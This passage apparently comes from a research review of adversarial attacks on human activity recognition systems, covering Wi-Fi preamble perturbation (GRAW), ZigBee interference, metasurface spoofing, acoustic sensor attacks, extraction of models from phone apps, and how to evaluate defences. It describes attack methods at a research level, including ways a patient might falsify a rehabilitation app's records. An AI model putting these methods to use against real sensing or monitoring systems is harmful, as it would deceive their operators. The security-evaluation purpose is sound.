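Kim and colleagues do the slow part of the attack, computing the perturbations, in advance. They use stored CSI recordings of complete activities and a bidirectional LSTM as the surrogate. Their method resembles FGSM but adds a multiple of the gradient rather than its sign, so it changes the input most where the surrogate's loss is most sensitive.

They then train a small generator network to produce similar perturbations from only the five most recent channel estimates, which cover 0.1 or 0.125 seconds, depending on the dataset. The generator doesn't need the start time or length of the target's window, or any information about what the person will do next.

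The simplest way to train it would be behavioural cloning, which makes the generator copy each stored perturbation as closely as possible. Generators trained in this way often do badly in conditions they haven't seen before. GRAW instead uses generative adversarial imitation learning, which adds a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's perturbations from the stored ones, and the generator learns to fool it:

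$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(v,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\log\big(1-D(v,\hat{a})\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, $v$ is the set of recent channel estimates, $a$ is the generator's perturbation and $\hat{a}$ is the stored one. $D$ is close to 1 when the discriminator classifies a perturbation as coming from the generator. The last term encourages variety.

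GRAW's generator learns only from the surrogate, so the attack works on another model only to the extent that the other model shares the surrogate's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning would be more direct, since it could reward the generator for lowering the target's accuracy, but the router can't measure that accuracy.

### One preamble for several antennas

The generator produces a separate change for each of the receiver's antennas, but every antenna hears the same preamble. Let $\mathbf{h}$ list the channel values at the antennas and $\mathbf{a}$ the changes that the generator wants. A single $b$ can only produce changes proportional to $\mathbf{h}$, so GRAW picks the one that comes closest:

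$$b = s\,\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{h}\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose that $s = 1$, the two channel values are 2 and 1, and the generator outputs target changes of +0.4 and −0.2. The formula gives $b = 0.6/5 = 0.12$, which produces changes of +0.24 and +0.12. The first antenna gets 60% of its target change, and the second gets a change in the wrong direction.

This compromise seems to weaken the attack only slightly in practice. Kim and colleagues compared GRAW with a hypothetical router that could send a separate preamble to each antenna. GRAW needed less than 1.9 decibels more power than this router to halve the target's accuracy, and the difference was below 0.1 decibels for reducing it to random guessing. The antennas may have needed similar changes most of the time.

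### Results on unlike models and over the air

GRAW reduced the accuracy of all seven target models to the level of random guessing. One target had the same architecture as the surrogate. The other six included a convolutional network, a transformer and a random forest, and three of the six used summary statistics or a frequency analysis of the CSI as input. The other remote attacks tested worked well on some of these models and poorly on others.

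One of those attacks, from *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing* (2024), alters known symbols in Wi-Fi packets in a similar way. In that paper's physical tests, with 35 participants over three months, it succeeded 90.47% of the time against activity recognition. Kim and colleagues had to resample the attack's inputs and adapt it to several antennas, which may have put it at a disadvantage in their comparison.

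GRAW's effect varied widely between activities. Against one LSTM, it reduced accuracy on falls to nearly zero but affected running much less. On the dataset that Kim and colleagues recorded, most perturbed samples received the label "turn". This is fine for privacy, where any wrong label will do, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a specific label such as "walking".

For the live test, Kim and colleagues ran GRAW on software-defined radios, which let a programmer control the transmitted signal. Computing each perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20-millisecond limit. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 decibels, GRAW succeeded more than 50% of the time, and the receiver still decoded 99.7% of packets correctly.

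Both of the attack figures need translating. Kim and colleagues define success as the share of the model's clean accuracy that the attack removes, so a rate of 50% means that a model with 90% accuracy falls to 45%. They define the perturbation-to-signal ratio as the average amplitude of the perturbation divided by that of the preamble. Amplitude ratios convert to decibels as 20 times the base-10 logarithm, so

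$$-4\ \text{dB} \;\rightarrow\; 10^{-4/20} \approx 0.63.$$

The perturbation averaged 63% of the preamble's amplitude, so it changed the receiver's channel estimates by a similar proportion. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the perturbation reached −2 decibels, or 79% of the preamble's amplitude. A household may not mind such large changes because Wi-Fi users don't look at CSI, but these changes are much larger than the term "adversarial example" suggests.

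Kim and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same strength on the same models, which would have been useful with changes this large. So many samples may have been labeled "turn" because the perturbation exploited a weakness shared by the surrogate and the target, or because the target gives that label to any badly distorted signal.

The communication figures also seem slightly inconsistent. At −3 decibels, the receiver decoded 96.3% of packets correctly, and 0.06% of bits were wrong. Kim and colleagues explain that the errors were concentrated in a few packets, most of which had nearly half their bits wrong. But if 3.7% of packets were that badly damaged, the overall bit error rate would be nearly 2%, so the two measures may not cover the same packets.

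### What "zero-knowledge" leaves out

Each of GRAW's tests used one dataset for both the surrogate and the target. Two of the three datasets each cover one room and six people, and Kim and colleagues don't mention using different people to train the two models. For those datasets, the surrogate and the target were therefore trained on data from the same room, and probably from the same people. GRAW has no information about the target model, but its surrogate was trained on very similar data.

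The third dataset covers 30 people in three environments and provides the only test of a change of surroundings. Kim and colleagues first trained the surrogate where the transmitter and receiver had a clear line of sight, then attacked where something blocked it. GRAW needed about the same power as a gradient attack with access to the entire recording. Two attacks that reuse precomputed perturbations needed more than 5 decibels to reduce accuracy to random guessing, a level at which the perturbation is about 1.8 times as large as the preamble. When they swapped the two conditions, GRAW removed 75% of the target's accuracy at −3 decibels, while behavioural cloning needed +3 decibels.

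This is good evidence that the generator works in a new environment, but the target in these tests had the same architecture as the surrogate. Kim and colleagues tested unfamiliar architectures and unfamiliar surroundings separately, and a real spying device would probably differ in both.

A household could reasonably record CSI in its own rooms, but the spying device is less likely to have learned from the same rooms and people, since its maker presumably trained it elsewhere. A better test would train the target on one set of homes and the surrogate on another. Kim and colleagues also expect users to switch on GRAW themselves and share the timing of their activities, so the system would have some help with timing after all.

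Few people could use GRAW today, because ordinary Wi-Fi chips and open-source router firmware don't let software alter the preamble. Kim and colleagues want manufacturers to build the feature in. They also advise using it only when necessary, because the stronger perturbations noticeably degrade the connection. GRAW could also interfere with activity recognition that the household wants, such as a fall alarm, a problem they leave to future work.

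### Interference from a second device

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *IS-WARS*, attacked Wi-Fi recognition without controlling the router. They used a ZigBee transmitter, a cheap low-power radio found in many smart-home devices. ZigBee shares the 2.4 GHz band with Wi-Fi, so its signal adds to the Wi-Fi signal at the receiver and distorts the CSI.

Kim and colleagues say that IS-WARS and four other earlier attacks require the target's model and full details of its input. But the attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments knew only the frequency band and could measure CSI by listening to Wi-Fi packets. GRAW is therefore less unusual in this respect than its comparison table suggests.

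The attacker in IS-WARS adjusts the ZigBee device's power, position and speed of movement to distort the features that a recogniser might use while keeping the Wi-Fi packets readable. They change one setting slightly in each direction, measure the effect on the CSI, and move towards the better value. This resembles the gradient estimates in a query attack, but the feedback comes from the radio channel rather than the classifier's outputs. The attacker doesn't train a surrogate classifier either, so IS-WARS is a black-box attack that is neither a transfer attack nor a query attack.

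Huang and colleagues tested it on a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers, using recordings of ten volunteers. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they included an ordinary, non-attacking ZigBee device as a control.

| Interference | Packets delivered | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.63% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.11% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.10% | 53% |
| Both | 47.42% | 59% |

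The ordinary device alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with 40 for the attacker. It also blocked many more packets, which would make it easier to notice. The 23-point difference may not come entirely from the attacker's careful choice of settings, because the ordinary device also stayed in one place and used a different ZigBee channel. Huang and colleagues describe 53% accuracy as close to random guessing, but random guessing among their five activities would be right only 20% of the time.

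Among the gentler activities, resting in bed was the easiest to disrupt, with 61.25% of samples misclassified. Huang and colleagues explain that a resting person barely disturbs the CSI, so the added interference looks like movement. An attacker may therefore need very little sophistication to make rest register as some kind of activity, but IS-WARS offers no way to choose which one.

Other researchers have used radio signals to make gesture recognisers output labels the attacker chose. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes one such attack, WiAdv, which succeeded more than 70% of the time against a Wi-Fi gesture recogniser. WiAdv uses black-box search because the receiver's signal processing has no usable gradient. Kim and colleagues object that attacks of this kind assume knowledge of the target's architecture and perfect synchronisation with its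 input.

### Recreating a recorded activity

In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) try to recreate the radio signal of a real activity rather than find a small change that fools a particular model. The recreated signal should fool any model that recognises the activity.

Their tool is a metasurface, a flat panel of small reflectors. Each reflector can switch between two states, one of which inverts the reflected wave. Leaving out noise, the receiver measures

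$$H = H_{\text{static}} + H_{\text{event}} + H_{\text{panel}}(c),$$

where the first term comes from the walls and furniture, the second from any moving person, and the third from the panel in configuration $c$. The attacker records someone walking, then looks for a sequence of configurations whose reflections add up to the same signal in an empty room.

A panel with $L$ reflectors has $2^L$ configurations, far too many to try them all. Kortz and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the effect of each configuration, then use gradient descent through the network to search for one. They call this network a surrogate too, but it models the panel and the room, not the target classifier.

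To train it, the attacker must know how the panel affects the victim's receiver, which they can never access. In the easiest settings that Kortz and colleagues consider, the attacker controls the transmitter or overhears the unencrypted channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send each other. The tests on activity recognition used two harder settings, in which the attacker can't observe the victim's channel. The attacker uses an eavesdropping antenna placed symmetrically to the victim's in one setting, and builds a physical replica of the victim's setup in the other. The classifier distinguished five activities, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows how often the classifier gave the intended label.

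| Input | Eavesdropping antenna | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's recordings of real activities | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Signals recreated by the panel | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| Recreated signals in shuffled order | 19.3% | 20.7% |

The shuffled signals have the same mix of strengths as the recreated ones but no recognisable movement. They scored no better than guessing, so the success of the recreated signals must depend on their pattern over time. GRAW's evaluation would have benefited from a similar check.

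The replica did worse mainly because the classifier recognised fewer than half of even the attacker's genuine recordings. With the antenna, the attacker recorded the same performances as the victim, but with the replica they had to act out the activities again. The difference resembles the drop in accuracy that Sah and Ghasemzadeh saw when they moved accelerometer models to new wearers. The replica results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points across five rounds of testing.

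Unlike GRAW and IS-WARS, this attack can target a chosen activity. But the attacker has to place a panel near the devices, and the room must stay unchanged between the preparation and the attack. The method also assumes that nobody is moving during the attack, because a real person's reflections would add to the false ones. It could make an empty room appear to contain someone walking, but hiding a real person's activity would be a different and harder task. Kortz and colleagues point out that the receiver's measurement resembles a genuine recording of the false activity, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

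### Millimetre-wave radar

Millimetre-wave radar recognises activities from the reflections of its own high-frequency signal. Xie, Jiang and colleagues published universal targeted attacks on such systems in 2023. A perturbation of this kind has to push many different recordings $x_i$ towards the same chosen label $t$, which in general means solving

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f'(x_i+\delta),\,t\big).$$

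An attacker with access to the target can use it as $f'$. For an attacker without that access, Xie and colleagues trained a surrogate by distillation, using artificially generated activity samples to make up for a shortage of real ones. Distillation still requires the target's outputs, which an attacker may not be able to get from a radar in someone else's home.

A universal perturbation suits a live attack because the attacker can prepare it before anyone moves. But Kim and colleagues class this work as a digital attack, one that changes the classifier's input directly. Their table also lists it as requiring the target's model, so they overlook the black-box version, as they did with IS-WARS. An attacker who wanted to deliver such a perturbation physically would still have to produce reflections that the radar's signal processing turns into the intended changes to the input.

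*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) describes a padding attack that eases the timing problem. The attack changes only the radar frames that don't contain the activity, which was enough to make models predict an activity the attacker chose. In most of the paper's black-box tests, padding worked better than attacks on the activity itself, though it used stronger perturbations. A live attacker could therefore transmit while the person is still, without having to react to their movements, but would still need some idea of where the input window begins and ends.

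Researchers have also fooled a millimetre-wave activity recogniser with ordinary metal reflectors, but this was a backdoor attack that relied on tampering with the training data.

### Sound and software against worn sensors

An accelerometer in a phone or watch measures acceleration from the movement of a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the right frequency can make the mass vibrate even when the device is still. The 2017 WALNUT study used this effect to attack accelerometers. *Siren Song* (2025) applied sound to mixed-reality headsets, which use motion sensors to track the wearer's head, and demonstrated four attacks on a real HoloLens 2.

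The tones usually have frequencies of thousands of hertz, but slow sampling can make them look like human movement. Suppose an accelerometer takes 50 readings a second while a tone makes its mass vibrate at 5,002 Hz. The mass completes 100 full vibrations and a small part of another between readings, so the readings trace out a 2 Hz wave, which is roughly the rhythm of walking. The attack fails if the sensor filters out the tone before sampling it.

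Sound can produce a false rhythm much more easily than a computed perturbation. To deliver the perturbations that Sah and Ghasemzadeh studied, an attacker would have to use sound to set 384 separate values across three axes, each with the right size and sign. This would require varying the tone continuously and knowing how the specific sensor chip responds on each axis. The acoustic attacks described here disturb the sensor's readings directly, without a perturbation computed on a surrogate activity model.

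Software is a more promising route for the patient with the rehabilitation app because the patient owns the phone. A program between the sensor and the app could change each reading exactly as intended. Song and colleagues designed their privacy perturbations to be applied at this point. The program still has no access to future readings, which is one reason their success rates were low even with access to the target model's weights.

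GRAW suggests that a patient without the weights might be able to compute perturbations on a surrogate using complete recordings, then train a generator to imitate them from the last few readings. Nobody appears to have tried this with motion sensors. If the app stores its readings and uploads them later, the patient may not need a generator, because they could edit the whole recording before it leaves the phone.

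Attackers can also tamper with the data used to train a wearable recogniser. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) considers systems that collect training data from the public, where a dishonest contributor can submit falsely labelled recordings. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) covers similar attacks and notes that some activities, such as sitting and standing, have similar motion patterns. Such attacks damage the model before anyone uses it, so they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could deliver a perturbation to a trained model.

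Nobody seems to have published an attack that delivers a transferred perturbation to a working wearable. Sah and Ghasemzadeh changed stored data, as did the later studies of worn sensors. The acoustic attacks reached real devices but didn't use perturbations from a surrogate. Testing a transferred perturbation on a working device wouldn't be especially difficult, at least by the software route. It would need a phone, a recogniser trained by someone else, and a program that alters the readings as they arrive, though the patient could get the same result more easily by having someone else carry the phone on a walk.

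## What white-box results say about real-world risk

Attackers with the target's weights nearly always do better than attackers using a surrogate, so it sounds odd to claim that white-box results understate real-world risk. Someone with the weights can run every white-box attack and also train a surrogate, so for the same target, input, budget and goal, their best attack must be at least as strong as any transferred one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) both rely on this argument.

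However, a published white-box score comes from a particular attack, which may not be the best one. Suppose a test uses $N$ windows. Let $R_A$ be the share that attack $A$ actually turns into errors, and $R^{*}$ the share that some allowed perturbation could turn into errors:

$$R_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_A(x_i)) \neq y_i\big] \;\le\; R^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i\big].$$

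The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $R_A$ can't exceed $R^{*}$, because the attack's perturbation $\delta_A$ comes from the same allowed set. This bound holds for both white-box and transferred attacks, but it doesn't determine which scores higher. A white-box score of 40% means that at least 40% of the windows are vulnerable, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

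*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why evaluators can only approximate the worst case. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate average accuracy, but finding the worst case means searching all allowed changes. For a 384-number accelerometer window, trying only two values for each number would take more than $10^{115}$ attempts.

A weak attack can make a network look much safer than it is. A larger budget still permits every smaller change, so the best possible attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. Yet when Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran a targeted single-step attack on their own UCI network, its success rate fell from 8.62% at a budget of 0.1 to 0.55% at 0.9. The iterative attack's success rate on the same network rose from 64.83% to 99.95%.

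### When the white-box attack fails

One common cause of failure is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Some defences cause it, deliberately or by accident, but it can also arise in ordinary training. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers of voting marks so confident that the computer often rounded their two output probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. The computed gradient was then zero, so an attack that followed its sign would change nothing. A different loss function solved the problem. An activity recogniser that separates walking from lying down with near-total confidence could plausibly have the same flaw.

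According to *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), some large time-series forecasting models round their inputs to a fixed set of values, which limits an attacker's access to gradients. In the same paper, larger models were generally more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, but size made no consistent difference under black-box attacks.

The standard way to detect a failed white-box attack is to compare it with a black-box attack on the same target. If a transferred perturbation does better within the same budget, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. This clearly happened with the decision tree in Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments.

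A decision tree's output stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, so it has no useful gradient. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked a tree directly with a region-based method, which looks for the closest region of feature space that the tree labels differently and moves the input to the nearest point there. With a budget of 0.5 on UCI, this fooled the tree about 40% of the time. With the same budget, examples made on a neural network with the basic iterative method fooled the tree 85.98% of the time.

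The region-based attack can't have been optimal as Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran it, although they describe it that way. If a perturbation within the budget fools the tree, a region with another label lies within the budget, and an optimal search would have found it. The attack may have measured distance with a different norm or searched only some of the regions. Different denominators don't explain the gap. The tree classifies 72.93% of clean windows correctly, so if the 40% was a share of all windows, it would be about 55% of the correctly classified ones.

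A budget of 0.5 is very large, and random changes of that size might also fool the tree quite often. But whatever made the transferred examples work, at least about 86% of the counted windows were vulnerable.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers for wearables, partly because examples computed directly on these models were less successful. But the direct attack on the nearest-neighbour model did about as well as the transferred one, and the low success rate on the tree is due more to a weak attack than to the model. The recommendation is better supported for targeted attacks, since on UCI the tree resisted the transferred iterative attack slightly better than the other four targets did.

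Black-box attacks have exposed the same problem in image defences. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that they were more effective than AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks, against two earlier defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other warning signs, such as a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, or an attack with no budget limit that still fails on some inputs. A single-step attack did beat an iterative one on the LSTM that Baronov and colleagues trained on household power data.

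A defence can show none of these signs and still not have reliable gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It showed none of five common signs but failed against an attack that averaged the gradient over the noise.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argued that much of the reported progress in white-box robustness was illusory because of gradient masking. This problem matters most when a white-box attack scores low. Ordinary activity recognisers usually leave less room for such an error. For example, the iterative attack on Sah and Ghasemzadeh's neural network scored 99.81%, so that score can't understate the worst case by more than 0.19 points.

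### Secret weights and the number of attackers

A white-box score can be accurate and still lead people to underestimate the risk. Suppose the company behind the rehabilitation app finds that a white-box attack succeeds 98% of the time. A transfer attack doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the company may decide that the danger is small because hardly anyone can see them. The figures in this table are invented to show the effect.

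| Attack | Success rate | Share of would-be attackers who can use it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98% | 0.1% | 0.00098 |
| Transfer | 35% | 50% | 0.175 |

Each product is the chance that a randomly chosen would-be attacker can use the attack and then succeeds on a given input. The transfer attack is much weaker, but it contributes about 179 times as much risk because far more people can use it. The company was wrong to treat secret weights as protection against everyone who lacks them.

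With these shares of attackers, transfer is the larger risk whenever its success rate is above 0.196%. This threshold is low, but some tested attacks fall below it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's single-step attack from UCI to MHEALTH had a success rate of 0.11% at the smallest budget, and many targeted attacks between datasets had a success rate of zero. The calculation also assumes that all attackers are equally motivated, but a disgruntled employee who has the weights might be far more likely to use them.

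The 0.1% could also change as soon as someone published the weights. Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs' principle and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if the owner can easily replace it and attackers can't learn anything about it from queries. A model's weights meet both conditions poorly. Replacing them means training a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses. Attackers can also copy much of a model's behaviour through queries, as Papernot and colleagues did.

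### Getting weights out of phones and watches

Access to a model's weights depends largely on where the model runs. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their weights closely. That is reasonable for a model on a server, but when a model runs inside a phone app, an attacker who installs the app has a copy of the model.

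*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that extracted 16,500 models from over 200,000 Android apps. Another group built a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). Encryption offers limited protection. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites earlier findings that 41% of machine-learning apps didn't protect their models at all, and that 66% of the protected ones were still extractable. Together, these figures imply that attackers could extract models from about 80% of the apps.

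Model extraction sometimes fails. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that a known method for copying models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot study. Some of the copies lacked details such as how to prepare the input, and others were invalid. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say that techniques based on memory or on side channels, such as timing, often work on a test bench but fail on real apps.

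An attacker who successfully extracts a model may still get only a compiled version, which can make predictions but can't compute gradients. One tool in the review converted 92.6% of 244 such models into a form that can compute gradients. PGD then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. In this case, the black-box tests badly understated the risk because attackers could obtain the weights.

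Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that app stores usually send the same model to every phone, so an attacker who unpacks one copy has white-box access to all of them. In their preliminary tests on a simple network, several defences gave some protection against an outsider but failed against an attacker with a copy from another device, because that copy also revealed the defence.

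Much less is known about watches and fitness bands. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, the small processors in many of these devices. The survey concluded that masking and obfuscation need too much computation for these chips, but that secure boot and hardware memory protection are practical. None of the extraction rates above is specific to activity recognisers, and nobody appears to have measured how often attackers can extract these models from commercial watches.

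### What a defender loses by being open

If secrecy offers some protection, a company might lose security by describing its defences. Fenaux and colleagues studied a narrow version of this problem, using nine attacks and 181 image models. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or one built to resist adversarial examples, and the attacker chooses either kind as a surrogate. The table shows the deployed model's average error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM.

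| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and causes an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender instead keeps the choice secret and uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, the expected error rate is 0.34 points lower, at 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker picks.

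Openness helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, openness made no difference on CIFAR-10 and a difference of 0.18 points on ImageNet. These effects are small, since 0.02 points on the 5,000 ImageNet test images is one image per model.

How much a defender loses by being open also depends on the game's rule that an open defender must commit to one kind of model. In a zero-sum game like this one, the defender could publish the probability of using each model and hide only which one is in use, without losing anything. The experiment therefore gives little reason to keep a defence policy secret, and it doesn't measure the harm from publishing weights.

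More importantly, transfer scores depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate added 4.61 points of error, while the best with a defended surrogate added 17.19. Most earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary surrogates. A transfer score is therefore also a lower bound on what an attacker without the weights could achieve, and a careless choice of surrogate can make it several times too low. Awad and colleagues' results suggest the same.

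### Changes that the test leaves out

A white-box attack's success rate is an upper bound on a transferred attack's only if both attacks choose from the same set of changes. If a test lets the attacker change each reading by at most 0.1, a patient could far exceed that limit by turning the phone upside down in their pocket, which reverses the sign of two axes. Even a perfect white-box attack within the limit would not show how the model handles an upside-down phone.

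Carlini and colleagues call norm-based limits highly restrictive and say that robustness within them doesn't imply robustness against more realistic attackers. With skeletons, for example, a larger change can be less noticeable than a smaller one, as it was with SMART, so a test that allows only small changes in joint position could exclude the less noticeable attack.

An attacker may also alter the software that prepares sensor data for the model, rather than the data itself. In a study reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, injecting code that changed image parameters during preprocessing compromised 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of their models. Code that swapped two accelerometer axes or changed their scale might also compromise an activity recogniser, and neither change would appear in an ordinary adversarial test.

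Most tests also attack one window at a time, although an app reads a stream of overlapping windows and may ignore a single odd label. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies attacks across windows on a classifier of beam-loss signals at a particle accelerator. Its attack makes a single change to the underlying signal, chosen to cause as many errors as possible across successive windows. The paper found smooth perturbations that cause such errors. If they also exist for motion data, an app that waits for several matching labels may be easier to fool than single-window tests suggest.

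### Where white-box results overstate the risk

There is just as good a case that white-box scores make activity recognition look more fragile than it is, most obviously because many attackers have neither the target's weights nor its training data. The near-zero transfer from UCI to MHEALTH at the smallest budget shows that a white-box score can be a poor guide to what someone with only a public dataset could do.

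Attacks can transfer poorly even when the attacker's model and the target are trained on the same recordings. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* tested this case on two activity datasets. Attacks transferred at most 0.2% of the time when the perturbation was 1% of the signal's amplitude. At 56% of the amplitude, they transferred 14.5% and 22.1% of the time, and the rate varied widely between pairs of models.

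Targeted attacks usually succeed even less often. In the gesture experiments, the surrogate's success rate on its hardest target was only 2.3%. A high untargeted success rate is therefore weak evidence that a patient who needs the label "walking" could get it.

Large perturbation budgets also make attacks look more dangerous than they are. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) argues that standard attacks leave artefacts in time series that people and anomaly detectors can easily spot. This gives little protection to a patient whose recordings nobody inspects. But a server could run a simple check for impossible accelerations, and most of the wearable experiments didn't include one.

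Attackers then have to deliver the perturbation. Carlini and colleagues write that a model vulnerable to norm-bounded changes is almost certainly vulnerable to realistic attackers too. That seems reasonable for images, where an attacker can often upload an edited file, but much less convincing when the experiment edits summary features directly, as Sah and Ghasemzadeh's did. Kim and colleagues needed a perturbation with more than half the amplitude of the Wi-Fi preamble to attack over the air.

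Routine processing can also remove a perturbation after delivery. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) tested four query attacks that tried to make a classifier label cats as dogs. After JPEG compression, only 1.33% to 18.67% of the adversarial images met the paper's strict criterion for keeping their effect, a loss of less than 0.05 in the classifier's confidence. The best attack stopped as soon as the classifier's confidence in "dog" passed 0.5, so an attacker who kept going might do better. Filtering and resampling could similarly weaken perturbations in accelerometer data, particularly those that change rapidly.

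The attacker also needs a reason to make the effort. For many uses of activity recognition, simple fraud, such as having someone else carry the phone, is probably a bigger problem than adversarial examples.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to first state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the rehabilitation app, the patient's goal is to make the app label most of an afternoon's sitting as walking. The patient knows which phone they have and which activities the app recognises, but not the model's weights, and can edit readings before the phone uploads them.

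A useful evaluation would run several attacks on the same target model and the same windows of sensor data, so that each comparison isolates one difficulty for the attacker.

| Test on the target | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Clean windows | Errors that occur without an attack |
| Random noise of the same size | The effect of size alone |
| Several white-box attacks | A lower bound on the worst case |
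| Transfer from a surrogate with the same training data | The effect of lacking the weights |
| Transfer from a surrogate trained on other people or another dataset | The effect of lacking the data as well |
| The same attack with an unknown window start and sampling rate | The effect of not knowing the input format |
| Queries, if the app returns labels or scores | The value of feedback from the target |

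To measure worst-case risk, the evaluator should count a window as vulnerable if any attack within the budget fools the model on it. At least 86% of the decision tree's windows would then count as vulnerable, no matter how poorly the direct attack did. To estimate the risk from a particular kind of attacker, the evaluator should count only the attacks that attacker could carry out.

Clean accuracy needs to appear beside every attack success rate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 configurations on medical images and found almost no correlation between success and the size or visibility of the perturbation. They sensibly conclude that success rates alone are inadequate. But they counted every wrong label after the attack as a success, and used models trained on everyday photographs without adapting them to medical images. Many of the errors could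 have existed before any attack, which would also explain why success barely depended on the perturbation.

Attacks should also be compared on equal terms. Suya and colleagues found that some new attacks had beaten older ones only because the older ones had less information. They recommend giving transfer attacks the same running time rather than the same number of steps, since a fast attack can take many more steps in that time and may then succeed more often. The evaluator should also try several surrogates, including a defended one if the target might have a defence.

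Budgets should appear in physical units as well as on the model's scale, so that readers can tell whether 0.1 means a faint vibration or a fifth of gravity. For the rehabilitation app, the most useful result would be each person's minutes of false walking in an afternoon. An average success rate of 50% could mean that the attack falsifies half of every patient's log, or all of some patients' logs and none of the others'.

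## Defences tested against transferred attacks

Researchers have tested most published defences for activity recognition and other time series against white-box attacks, but few have tested them against transferred perturbations. For at least one defence for skeleton-based models, the two kinds of test lead to opposite conclusions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the model learns from and leaves its architecture alone. Its min-max problem asks for weights $\theta$ that withstand the worst allowed perturbation. Nobody can find that perturbation exactly for a deep network, so developers use the perturbation $\delta_A$ from some particular attack:

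$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_\theta(x+\delta_A,\,y)\big], \qquad J_\theta(x+\delta_A,\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y).$$

Training can reduce the left-hand side of the inequality in two ways. It may make the model robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. It may instead make the loss so curved around each input that the attack follows a poor direction, even though better perturbations exist.

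*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that image networks trained on single-step attacks can be more vulnerable to perturbations made on another network than to those made with their own weights, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. The test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, perturbed by up to a sixteenth of the pixel range. Adversarial training cut one network's error rate under its own single-step attack from 69.6% to 26.6%, but only from 43.8% to 36.3% when the perturbations were made on a different, undefended network.

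Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made against other, already trained networks to the training data. The new model can't weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. They also prove that a model that resists the training attacks has bounded error on a future black-box attack, provided that attack is not much stronger on average. One of their models won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences.

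Transferred attacks have become stronger. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an attack that fooled eight image defences 82% of the time on average. The attack computed its perturbations on four ordinary networks at once and blurred the gradients, without using knowledge of the defences. An attacker who suspects that the target was adversarially trained can also use an adversarially trained surrogate, which made Awad and colleagues' attacks much more effective against robust image models.

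### Results on time series

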